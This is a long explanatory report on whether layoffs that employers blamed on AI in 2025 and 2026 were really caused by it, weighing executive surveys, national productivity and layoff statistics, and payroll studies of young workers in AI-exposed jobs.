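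The survey is evidence against the idea that AI was already replacing workers at most companies, but it covers firms of all sizes, and the disputed layoffs happened at very large ones. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives at about the same time and reported results by company size. Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller ones expected modest growth. At a company with 10,000 employees, that reduction would be 70 people. Block cut 4,000 from a staff of about that size, so either AI was far more useful there than at most large companies or Block also had other reasons.

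S&P Global, a financial data company, found a similar difference in size. In S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026), which used data from November 2025, the share of large enterprises reporting fewer employees because of AI was 8 percentage points higher than the share reporting more. That could mean that 10% had cut jobs and 2% had added them, or that 40% had cut and 32% had added. S&P Global also found that 994 of the 1,200 companies in its global share index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, and concluded that AI could not be the only cause.

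Executives expected larger effects later. Yotzov and colleagues found that 26% of the executives they surveyed expected AI to reduce employment at their firm over the next three years. The average expected fall was 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs in the four countries. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, but only a subsample of British firms answered that question.

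By contrast, 99% of chief executives surveyed by the consulting firm Mercer expected AI and automation to reduce headcount within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. The figure gives almost no indication of how many jobs will be lost, because it counts anyone who expected "at least some" reduction, however small, and it includes automation without AI.

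### Cuts made on AI's promise

Davenport and Srinivasan asked whether companies had cut jobs because of what AI was doing or because of what it might do. They surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, in December 2025 according to Cheapism. The best-known result is that only 2% of cuts were of the first kind, but that is not quite what they found. The 2% is a share of organizations, and it includes only large cuts. Work Forward quotes the main answers:

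| What the organization had done | Share |
|---|---:|
| Made low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Made large cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hired fewer people in anticipation of AI | 29% |
| Made large cuts because of actual AI implementation | 2% |
| Anything else | 9% |

The last row is the share left over if each executive could give only one answer, as the total suggests. It would include companies that had done nothing and any that had made small or moderate cuts because AI had taken over some work. Up to 11% of organizations could therefore have cut some jobs for that reason, though the true share is probably lower.

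The institute that ran the survey chose a more dramatic comparison. The title of Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) seems to come from dividing 60% by 2%. But the 60% includes anticipatory cuts of every size, while the 2% includes only large replacement cuts. Comparing large cuts with large cuts gives a ratio of about ten to one:

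21% ÷ 2% = 10.5

The ten-to-one ratio still strongly supports the view that most companies making large AI-related cuts were acting on what they expected the technology to do. It does not show that they were lying, since a company can be truthful about cutting jobs because of what it expects from AI.

The 60% figure is harder to believe. That same winter, more than 90% of executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment at their firms. Some may have cut jobs in the hope of using AI and still answered that AI itself had no effect. The institute may also have surveyed larger companies, or ones especially interested in AI. Even so, it would be surprising if 60% of companies had already dismissed people because of AI while large American companies expected it to reduce their headcount by only 0.7% in the coming year.

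The institute also advises companies on measuring their gains from AI, and its sponsor, Scaled Agile, sells AI training, so both benefit from the report's advice to measure and train more. Those recommendations call for caution. The ratio between anticipatory and replacement cuts calls for less, because a sample of AI enthusiasts would probably have raised both numbers.

### The managers who said they stress AI

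Resume.org, a website for people writing résumés, asked 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025 how they explained layoffs and hiring freezes. According to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 17% said it described them exactly to say that they emphasized AI because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints, and another 42% said it described them somewhat. The combined figure of 59% therefore includes many managers who seemed to admit to AI-washing only in part.

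The question combines whether managers emphasize AI with why they do. A manager who emphasizes AI because it really did reduce the work has no obvious answer to choose, and might settle for "somewhat". Emphasizing AI can also exaggerate its role without making it a false reason.

Another question in the same poll helps to show how many could have been misleading people. NJBIA reports that 45% of managers said AI had little or no effect on staffing, 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and 9% said it had fully replaced some roles. If all 1,000 managers answered both questions, the overlap between those who stressed AI and those who had seen little effect has limits:

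- At least: 59% + 45% − 100% = 4%
- At most: 45%

So between 4% and 45% of the managers stressed AI even though it had hardly affected staffing, which means outright AI-washing could be anywhere from rare to very common. The published totals don't narrow this range, but Resume.org could do so by comparing each manager's two answers.

The reliability of the 59% also depends on how Resume.org found its managers. In a random sample of 1,000, chance would normally move the figure by no more than about 3 points either way. But companies like Resume.org usually buy answers from online panels, whose members receive small payments and can qualify by claiming a job title. Yotzov and colleagues warn that as many as 80% of respondents may be impostors in paid online surveys of people such as senior executives. For their own surveys, central bank and university staff recruited executives by telephone,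 verified their identities and did not pay them.

Respondents who falsely claimed to be hiring managers could change the result a lot. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 were not hiring managers, and 270 of them agreed with the statement because agreeing is easy. Then 320 of the 700 real managers agreed, or 46% instead of 59%. The poll is reasonable evidence that some managers consider AI a convenient explanation, but it can't establish that most companies do. Hiring managers also rarely write the statements that chief executives make to investors.

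An earlier Resume.org poll is more useful for comparing reasons. In *6 in 10 Companies Plan To Lay Off Employees in 2026* (2025), business leaders whose companies were making or planning layoffs most often cited economic uncertainty (55%), followed by tariffs and trade policy (39%) and AI (35%). In the Challenger tally for 2025, employers attributed about seven times as many cuts to AI as to tariffs. The poll counts companies and allows several reasons, while the tally counts jobs and allows one, so their results can differ. But the poll is consistent with the suspicion that employers talk about tariffs less in public than in private.

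### From weak returns to AI-washing

Fortune used the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, as Rogelberg had used PwC's, to question whether AI was really behind the layoffs. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A company that replaces employees with AI saves their wages.
2. It should therefore see a financial benefit.
3. Most companies have seen none.
4. So AI has not replaced the people whom companies say it has.

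The third step is about companies in general, but the conclusion is about the few that blamed AI for layoffs. Suppose 1,000 companies match PwC's results, so that about 440 have benefited from AI and 560 have not. If 50 blame AI for layoffs, all 50 could be among the 440. An average also hides differences between heavy and light users of AI. According to PwC, chief executives who reported both lower costs and higher revenue were two to three times as likely as others to have built AI extensively into their products and decisions. A software company and a restaurant chain each count once in such a survey, but AI can take over much more of a programmer's work than a restaurant worker's.

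Gartner came closer to examining the right companies. It surveyed 350 executives at businesses with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune that 80% of them reported workforce reductions, but those reductions did not correlate with higher returns. If AI had cheaply taken over the work of the people who left, one would expect the companies that made cuts to earn higher returns. This is better evidence for the critics than PwC's 56%. However, only about 70 of the companies had made no reductions, a small comparison group, and some of those may have earned equally good returns by using AI to sell more.

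Timing is another problem. Imagine a company whose AI system takes over the work of 100 clerks in October. Each clerk cost $80,000 a year and receives $50,000 in severance:

- Wages saved by the end of November: 100 × $80,000 × 2/12 ≈ $1.3 million
- Severance paid: 100 × $50,000 = $5 million

A chief executive who answers a survey at the end of November could truthfully report no financial benefit from AI, even though it is doing all of the clerks' work. The company would need seven and a half months to recover the severance alone, and longer to recover what it spent on the system. According to Fortune, Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, suggests that heavy early spending on AI may similarly be hiding later gains on a larger scale.

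The layoffs may also be reducing the returns from AI. Mark Ma argued in Fortune (2026) that they turn employees against the technology. If they do, a company that cut jobs because it believed in AI could gain little from it.

Executives may not know what AI has earned them either. Those whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 44% said that generative AI was the type whose returns were hardest to measure. Baslandze and colleagues tested this by asking finance executives about productivity in two ways. They first asked how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They then asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated productivity from the answers:

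implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

This gave only 0.6%. The researchers think sales take time to reflect better work, and the executives did expect the implied gain to reach 1.8% in 2026. But the executives could equally have been too optimistic in their first answer. Either way, their answers to two questions about the same year differed by a factor of three, so a yes-or-no answer about financial benefit can't be very precise.

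Company accounts provide evidence that doesn't depend on executives' guesses. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared AI use with revenue per employee at large US companies through 2025 and found that heavier users did not consistently do better. If AI were replacing many employees without hurting sales, revenue per employee should have risen. But companies with less productive staff may have had more reason to adopt AI, which would hide an improvement.

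Even a perfect measure of AI's returns would test only for replacement cuts, which companies make because AI is already doing the work. Weak returns are evidence against those cuts, but not against anticipatory cuts, which managers make before the returns arrive, or cuts to fund AI, which companies make while they are still paying for it. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* estimates that 79% of "AI layoffs" have been unrelated to AI, but describes many of them as moving people and budgets toward AI products. Some of those would count here as cuts to fund AI, so the 79% depends heavily on what "unrelated" means.

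Good returns would not prove that AI caused layoffs, either. In a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, only 17% of executives whose companies had become more productive with AI said they had cut jobs as a result, according to Yahoo Finance's *Companies getting a productivity boost from AI* (2025). The others presumably used the time saved to produce more, or expected to hire fewer people.

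### Had returns risen by mid-2026?

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a later survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that AI use had grown but that its effect on profits was no more widespread. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries and ran from 4 May to 8 June. Among organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share using AI agents beyond the pilot stage had risen from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of all respondents who said AI had contributed to their organization's operating profit was 37%, about the same as in 2025. The share who said AI accounted for at least 5% of that profit and had brought significant value was also unchanged, at only 6%.

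Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. The price of AI may be one reason profits had not followed. A fifth said operating costs had limited their organization's use of it, and Michael Chui of McKinsey noted that companies' consumption was growing faster than prices were falling. An AI system could therefore take over an employee's work and still save little money, which is another weakness in the argument from returns.

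McKinsey's results on jobs cast more doubt on cuts made in anticipation of AI. In mid-2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% said it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in who responded doesn't explain it. Managers evidently overestimated how soon AI would let them employ fewer people, and companies that cut staff in advance rely on that kind of forecast.

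McKinsey's 14% is another reason to doubt the claim that 60% of organizations had cut jobs in anticipation of AI by December 2025. Either the survey behind that claim reached unusual companies, or many of McKinsey's respondents did not count cuts made in anticipation of AI as cuts that AI had contributed to.

Despite the missed forecast, expectations rose again, and 39% now expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year. If they were as overoptimistic about the technology as the previous year's respondents, the real share would be about 17%:

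39% × 14 ÷ 32 ≈ 17%

In a 2026 survey of 2,850 executives for the employment company G-P, 73% said that their AI investments had fallen short of expectations, according to HRD's *7 in 10 employers ready to cut AI budgets*. An investment can fall short of expectations and still have returns, as when a company hopes to save $10 million and saves $4 million.

These results may already be out of date for the layoffs announced in November. METR estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so they would have roughly tripled in the half year after McKinsey's survey closed. Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat their questions twice a year from 2026, which should show whether companies are keeping up. Profits are likely to rise more slowly than the models improve, since even among large organizations, the share using agents widely took a year to grow from 27% to 40%.

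## What national employment data show about AI and job losses

Official employment data offer a way to check AI's effects without relying on what executives say. If AI were replacing workers across the economy, employment would shrink in occupations whose work it could do, people from those occupations would struggle to find work, and the remaining workers would produce more per hour. In early 2026, journalists writing about AI-washing relied mainly on two studies that had looked for these signs, one from the Yale Budget Lab and one from Oxford Economics.

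### How the Yale Budget Lab measures disruption

The Budget Lab, a research center at Yale University, published its first study of AI and jobs on 1 October 2025. Its authors included Martha Gimbel and Molly Kinder, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. Both later suggested why executives might blame AI for layoffs.

The study's main measure is the occupational mix, the shares of all workers employed in each occupation. The data come from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, as Friedman, in *AI and Jobs*, notes. To measure how far the mix has moved from its starting point, the researchers used an index of dissimilarity:

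D = ½ × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|)

Here a₁ is the first occupation's share of all workers in the starting month, b₁ is its share in a later month, and n is the number of occupations. The vertical bars mean absolute value, so a rise in share counts the same as an equal fall.

Take an economy with three occupations:

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share three years later | Difference |
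|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clerks | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| Shop workers | 50% | 49% | 1 point |
| Nurses | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

The differences add up to 10 points, and half of that is 5, so 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. The formula halves the sum because each move counts twice, once in the occupation that shrinks and once in the one that grows.

The index doesn't show why the mix changed. In this example, AI may have replaced clerks, or hospitals may have hired more nurses because the population was aging. The researchers therefore compared the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. If AI were unusually disruptive, the index should have risen faster this time.

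The index also misses job losses that affect every occupation equally. If AI eliminated a tenth of the jobs in each occupation, each occupation's share of employment would stay the same and the index would be zero. The researchers also looked at unemployment to cover this possibility.

The researchers used AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the researchers' summary of their study, defines highly exposed jobs as those with the largest share of tasks on which ChatGPT could save significant time. If AI were displacing workers, a growing share of unemployed people should have last worked in such jobs. A hypothetical rise in that share from 30% in 2022 to 45% in 2025 would be a warning sign even if total unemployment hadn't changed.

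### What the Budget Lab found

In the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the occupational mix changed slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers or the internet. According to the marketing company Stan Ventures, the study found that by 2002, six years into the internet period, the mix had moved about 7 percentage points since 1996, and the change in the AI period was running about one point higher. But the faster change began before ChatGPT came out, so generative AI can't have started it.

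The other tests didn't find disruption either. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from highly exposed jobs.

The Budget Lab reached the same conclusion in the update that Rogelberg reported in early February 2026, a few days after the layoffs at Amazon, Pinterest and Dow. It found that people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer than before, and it called anxiety about AI's current effect on jobs "largely speculative". Gimbel expected the next big test to come in a recession, when companies would have more reason to adopt AI widely. Gimbel also said people might still lose their jobs to AI within five years.

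By June, the Budget Lab still saw only a modest effect, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. AI was changing the content of jobs more than eliminating them, and an occupation's AI use was unrelated to changes in its employment or unemployment.

These results are good evidence against very large losses, but the tests can't detect small ones. US employers, including governments, have roughly 158 million employees. From 2023 to November 2026, they attributed 214,218 announced job cuts to AI. Suppose AI really eliminated all of those jobs and everyone who lost one moved to a different occupation:

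214,218 ÷ 158,000,000 ≈ 0.14%

The index would rise by about 0.14 points, about a seventh of the one-point difference that the researchers considered unremarkable. It would therefore look almost the same whether every employer had told the truth about AI or none had. The researchers acknowledged in the Brookings article that their method would detect a house burning down but might miss "a small fire starting on the stove".

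Another weakness is that exposure measures what AI could do, which may differ from what companies use it for. The researchers found little correlation between exposure and how people used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Coding dominated Claude's use, while law, finance and medicine were slower to adopt AI because of regulation and risk. If companies use AI heavily in only two of ten exposed occupations, averaging all ten could hide job losses in those two.

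Friedman objects that the official categories don't show changes within a job. A paralegal who used to search for relevant cases and now checks an AI tool's search results is still counted as a paralegal. This is a fair criticism of the data as a measure of how AI is changing work, but it matters less for layoffs, since the paralegal still has a job.

### Oxford Economics and the productivity test

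The consultancy Oxford Economics published *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* on 7 January 2026. It acknowledged anecdotal evidence that AI was already causing job losses in vulnerable industries, but concluded that companies weren't replacing workers with AI "on a significant scale".

Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, set out the argument. Employers had attributed nearly 55,000 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of all announced cuts, compared with 245,000 that they attributed to market and economic conditions. (The Challenger totals for those months give 4.7%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.)

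This part of the argument is much weaker now, because AI's share rose to 20.6% in the same months of 2026. It is inconsistent to cite the low share in January as evidence that AI hardly mattered, then dismiss the much higher share in November as mere talk.

Oxford Economics' other argument relies on labor productivity, or output per hour worked, rather than on employers' explanations. If an insurer's 100 clerks settle 1,000 claims a week, and AI lets 80 clerks working the same hours each settle as many, productivity rises by 25%. If many companies were doing this, national productivity should be growing faster, but Oxford Economics wrote that it generally isn't.

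Oxford Economics described productivity as "weak and volatile" in the United States, Japan, the eurozone and Britain since generative AI appeared, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI’s Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared*. US productivity grew quickly after the pandemic, but Oxford Economics thought this was probably because companies had kept more staff than they needed and were now using them more efficiently.

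### What productivity has done since

US productivity looked much stronger the next day, 8 January, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that it had grown at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. An annual rate assumes that the quarter's growth continues for a year, so the increase within the quarter was about 1.2%. Productivity was up 1.9% from a year earlier.

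In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised the quarterly rate to 5.2% after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. Productivity growth slowed to 2.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6%, then revised it to 4.9% on 8 December (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*).

In its December release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics called this the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2020. It must therefore have lowered its estimate for the third quarter of 2025, which had stood at 5.2% in March. With revisions this large, growth over a longer period is a better guide:

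| Period | Annual productivity growth |
|---|---:|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Average since 1947 | 2.2% |

US productivity is growing clearly faster than it did in the 2010s, though only slightly faster than its long-run average. Oxford Economics can therefore no longer cite weak productivity growth to rule out large-scale replacement of workers by AI.

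This doesn't mean that AI has replaced workers on a large scale. Productivity grew 0.9 percentage points faster in the latest year than it did on average from 2007 to 2019. If AI had caused all of that by replacing workers while output stayed the same, it would have eliminated about 1.4 million jobs in a year:

0.009 × 158,000,000 ≈ 1,400,000

Employers attributed only 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, about a tenth as many. Most of the faster growth must have come from other sources, such as AI helping people who kept their jobs, better equipment, or more efficient use of existing staff. Growth since 2019 also includes several years when generative AI was unavailable or hardly used.

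The same arithmetic weakens the original argument. If AI had taken over all the work in the jobs that employers said it eliminated in 2025, national productivity would have risen by about 0.03%. That increase is too small to detect in figures that the bureau later revises by a whole percentage point. Slow growth in 2025 would have been evidence against the claim that AI had replaced millions of workers, but not evidence that the employers who cited AI were wrong.

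In March, Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) found plenty of evidence that AI was raising productivity by helping people do their jobs better. It argued that mass unemployment would require both huge productivity gains and AI that mainly replaced people, a combination it considered improbable.

One of its economists, Michael Pearce, also forecast that the US economy would grow by about 2.8% in 2026 while adding fewer than 40,000 jobs a month, according to AllMind's *Top analyst warns the economy is figuring out how to grow*. Pearce expected AI and earlier research to raise productivity, but attributed the flat workforce to an aging population and lower immigration. If he is right, an economy can grow fast with weak hiring even when AI replaces few people.

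### AI-attributed cuts as a share of all layoffs

The official count of layoffs comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which covers about 21,000 workplaces. Each month it estimates how many people employers hired, how many quit, and how many the employers dismissed. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) put layoffs and discharges at 21.2 million in 2025. They ran at about 1.7 million a month in 2026, so AI-attributed cuts can be compared with the total in both years:

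- 2025: 54,836 ÷ 21,200,000 ≈ 0.26%
- January to July 2026: 112,713 ÷ (7 × 1,700,000) ≈ 0.9%

The job cuts that employers attributed to AI were equivalent to about 0.26% of layoffs in 2025 and 0.95% in the first seven months of 2026. They peaked in May 2026 at the equivalent of 2.3% of a typical month's layoffs.

These percentages give a sense of scale, but the two counts measure different things. The Bureau of Labor Statistics count includes people fired for misconduct, people whose seasonal jobs have ended, and people suspended without pay for more than a week. A garden center that lets 40 workers go every October and hires 40 every April adds 40 layoffs a year to the total, although none of its jobs has permanently disappeared. Excluding such cases would make AI's share larger.

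Leaving attrition and long-term plans out of the Challenger count, on the other hand, would make it smaller.

AI layoffs could easily go unnoticed in the national total. Layoffs rose by 153,000 in March 2026, to 1.867 million, according to Khaleej Times' *US job openings drop in March; hires increase sharply* (2026). That one-month increase is larger than all the AI-attributed cuts from January to November.

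The information industry includes software publishing, telecommunications, film and broadcasting. According to YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges Rate* (2026), its employers dismissed 2.5% of their workers in January 2026 and 2.0% in February, compared with 1.1% in February 2025. The industry employs around 2.8 million people, so employers dismissed roughly 70,000 workers in January and 56,000 in February.

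Layoffs surged during the AI-washing debate in an industry where companies use a lot of AI, but employers across all industries attributed only 12,304 cuts to AI in those two months. Some of the layoffs may have been part of plans that employers announced the previous October, when they attributed 31,039 cuts to AI. Even so, employers probably gave other reasons for most of the surge, such as restructuring or the end of film projects.

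The surge doesn't seem to have lasted either. In July, 2.5% of the industry's workers left their jobs for any reason, compared with 2.8% a year earlier.

### What national totals can and can't refute

By late 2026, national data provided strong evidence against the claim that AI had already put millions of Americans out of work, but were much less useful for judging whether it had replaced thousands.

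One reason national employment data may not show job losses caused by AI is that total employment changes only by the difference between hires and departures. In 2025, US employers hired 63.0 million people, and 62.8 million left their jobs. If a bank replaces 500 clerks with AI while hospitals hire 500 nurses, total employment stays the same, but the clerks have still lost their jobs to AI.

For the same reason, a stable total is weak evidence of whether any one company told the truth. The Budget Lab studied occupations across the whole country, not Amazon in particular, though Rogelberg wrote that its findings gave some support to Amazon's claim that its cuts weren't due to AI. If AI had replaced all 30,000 people in Amazon's two rounds of layoffs, that would have been 0.02% of US employees, far too few to affect the results.

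Even if national data had shown AI replacing millions of people, that would not have proved that any particular company cut jobs because of AI. A retailer could still have blamed AI for layoffs caused by falling sales.

More detailed employment data can make a company's explanation more or less believable. Suppose an accounting firm says that widely available software has made half of its bookkeepers unnecessary. Its competitors could buy the same software, so if the firm is right, the number of bookkeepers nationally should soon start to fall. If that number stayed steady for two years, there would be reason to doubt the firm. This reasoning works less well for a company like Block, which developed its own tools and says it was ahead of others in using them.

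### Studies of employment in 2026

Economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, including a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reviewed the research available by the summer of 2026. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, they concluded that AI's effect on total employment was probably small.

The economists divided workers into five equal groups by AI exposure and followed their unemployment rates. Since 2022, the rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were putting many people out of work, one would expect a larger increase in the most exposed group. The similar increases suggest that the labor market had weakened for almost everyone, for reasons such as higher interest rates.

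However, unemployment rates can miss some displaced workers. A programmer who loses her job to AI doesn't count as unemployed if she becomes a delivery driver or stops looking for work.

In March, economists at Anthropic found no detectable rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers highly exposed to AI, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, but the Stanford economists found much the same using a different measure of exposure.

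Federal Reserve economists studied coding-heavy jobs, where an effect from AI was most likely to show. According to SIEPR, they found that employment in these jobs was still growing, though more slowly than before. Slower growth can also mean that there are fewer jobs because of AI. If the number of programmers grew by 1% but would have grown by 4% without AI, then AI reduced employment in the occupation by about 3%. But companies had hired too many programmers during the pandemic, so growth would probably have slowed even without AI.

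A study of companies that pay for AI found that their employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted it. The companies that spent the most per employee accounted for the increase. Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs, who had called AI an excuse for layoffs, co-wrote the study.

The study shows that heavy spending on AI doesn't necessarily lead a company to shrink. It doesn't show that AI caused the growth, because a company that is growing can afford more AI and also needs more staff. The data came from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, and its customers include an unusually large number of technology firms.

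Denmark has better data because researchers there could link workers' use of AI to records of their jobs and pay. Humlum and Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and found no significant effect on wages or hours, according to Digital Applied. SIEPR says AI changed which tasks people did, but not whether they had a job. The study covered 2023 and 2024, before most companies had AI agents that could do long tasks, so it is weak evidence about layoffs in 2026.

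The studies that do find job losses mostly concern young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) now updates these figures every month, using records from the payroll company ADP.

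Young workers can lose jobs even when total employment is stable. Suppose an occupation has 10,000 young workers and 90,000 older ones. If the number of young workers falls by 15% and the number of older ones rises by 2%, the occupation loses 1,500 young workers but gains 1,800 older ones, so it grows by 300 overall. A study of the occupation's total employment would miss the losses among young workers. Most of the studies that find no effect can't rule this out.

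Yotzov and colleagues' survey of nearly 6,000 executives also implied job losses, totaling about 120,000 in the US over three years. This is consistent with the other studies, because a loss that small wouldn't show up in any of the national measures.

### Unemployment and hiring in late 2026

US unemployment fell from 4.4% at the end of 2025 (AllMind) to 4.1% in October 2026 (Inland News Today), even as employers blamed AI for more job cuts. Employers laid off 1% of workers in October, close to the lowest share on record (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*).

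The unemployment rate fell again in November, to 4.0%, but mainly because fewer people were looking for work. The labor force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

The low unemployment rate could therefore be hiding some job losses. The labor force has roughly 170 million people, so a rate of 4.0% means that about 6.8 million are unemployed. If the labor force had not shrunk over the year, and the additional million people were all unemployed, the rate would be higher:

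(6.8 million + 1 million) ÷ (170 million + 1 million) ≈ 4.6%

This is an extreme case, because many of those people have probably retired or left the country. Even a rate of 4.6% would be far from mass unemployment. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong" and thought most people who wanted to work already had jobs.

The November job losses also weren't concentrated in work that generative AI can do. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Some of the office jobs in those industries may have gone to AI, but the industries also include physical work that generative AI can't do, such as cleaning hotel rooms and loading trucks. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, which Rainey attributed partly to investment in AI.

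Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data company Lightcast, reached a similar conclusion in October. She told Human Resources Director that some people were saying AI was replacing workers "en masse", but that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". The article's headline cited the 112,713 job cuts that employers had attributed to AI by July, but said the data weren't "buying it". Those cuts amounted to only 0.07% of US employees, so Magrini could be right that there was no mass replacement even if AI had caused every one of them.

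Weak hiring during economic growth is a more suggestive sign of AI's influence. In the third quarter of 2026, the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, while employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month. Businesses outside farming increased their output at a rate of 4.9% without increasing hours worked. Mutikani wrote that the surge in productivity could explain the weak job growth. AI may have contributed to this without causing many layoffs, if companies used it for additional work instead of hiring people.

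## Whether AI reduced hiring instead of causing layoffs

Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs, who had called AI an excuse for layoffs, thought AI was having more effect on hiring. She told CBS News that companies were hiring less because they realized they could do more with fewer people. If she is right, the layoffs that companies blamed on AI could have had other causes, even while AI was making jobs harder to find.

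### Jobs that disappear without an announcement

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims clerks, and 120 of them quit or retire each year. If software takes over a tenth of the work, the insurer can hire 20 replacements instead of 120, and a year later it has 900 clerks. AI has eliminated 100 jobs, but the insurer has dismissed nobody and has no layoffs to announce, so neither the Challenger tally nor the government's count of layoffs would include them. Applicants lose out, and they can't know that the insurer would have hired them a year earlier.

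SIEPR reports that human resources executives say AI's effects are more evident in merged roles and avoided hiring. When companies hire less, recent graduates are among the first to suffer. Their unemployment rate in the United States was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. That rise could have many causes, so researchers have examined whether young people are doing worse specifically in jobs that AI can do.

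### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known attempt is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). It uses the records of ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. A revision under the same title (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026. These companies had between 3.5 million and 5 million employees in the sample each month.

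The economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and workers into six age groups. They then compared how employment had changed in each since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. An invented example with 2,500 workers shows the reasoning:

| Workers | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aged 22 to 25, exposed jobs | 200 | 180 | −10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, other jobs | 300 | 360 | +20% |
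| Older, exposed jobs | 800 | 960 | +20% |
| Older, other jobs | 1,200 | 1,440 | +20% |

If the number of young workers in exposed jobs had also grown by 20%, there would be 240 of them. There are 180, or 25% fewer. Comparing them with older workers helps to rule out other explanations. If the cause were weaker demand for software or customer support, older people in those jobs would probably have fallen behind too.

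In the ADP data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across all ages still grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This is consistent with the Yale Budget Lab's finding that the mix of occupations was stable.

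The gap came from hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers, and their departure rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. If companies had been dismissing young people to replace them with AI, one would expect the opposite. However, the latest rates cover the year to January 2026, and employers announced most of 2026's AI-attributed cuts after that.

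### Allowing for each company's fortunes

The original version of the study reported a relative decline of 13%. It allowed for shocks to individual companies by comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company at the same time. To see why this matters, suppose a software company with many exposed jobs loses customers and cuts every kind of job by 20%, while a supermarket chain with few exposed jobs expands every kind by 10%. Combined figures for the two companies would show exposed jobs doing worse, although neither company treated them differently from its other jobs.

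That estimate has since become less certain. The economists improved the way they matched job titles to occupations, then applied their original sample rules to the new data. The decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank by more than half, to about 5%, and could easily be due to chance. In the next most exposed fifth, the decline grew slightly, to about 12%, and remained statistically significant.

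Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen now emphasize the 19% gap, which doesn't depend on these modeling choices. But it doesn't account for shocks to individual companies, so the larger number isn't stronger evidence that AI was the cause. They acknowledge "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused in their summary in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

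### Interest rates and the end of the technology boom

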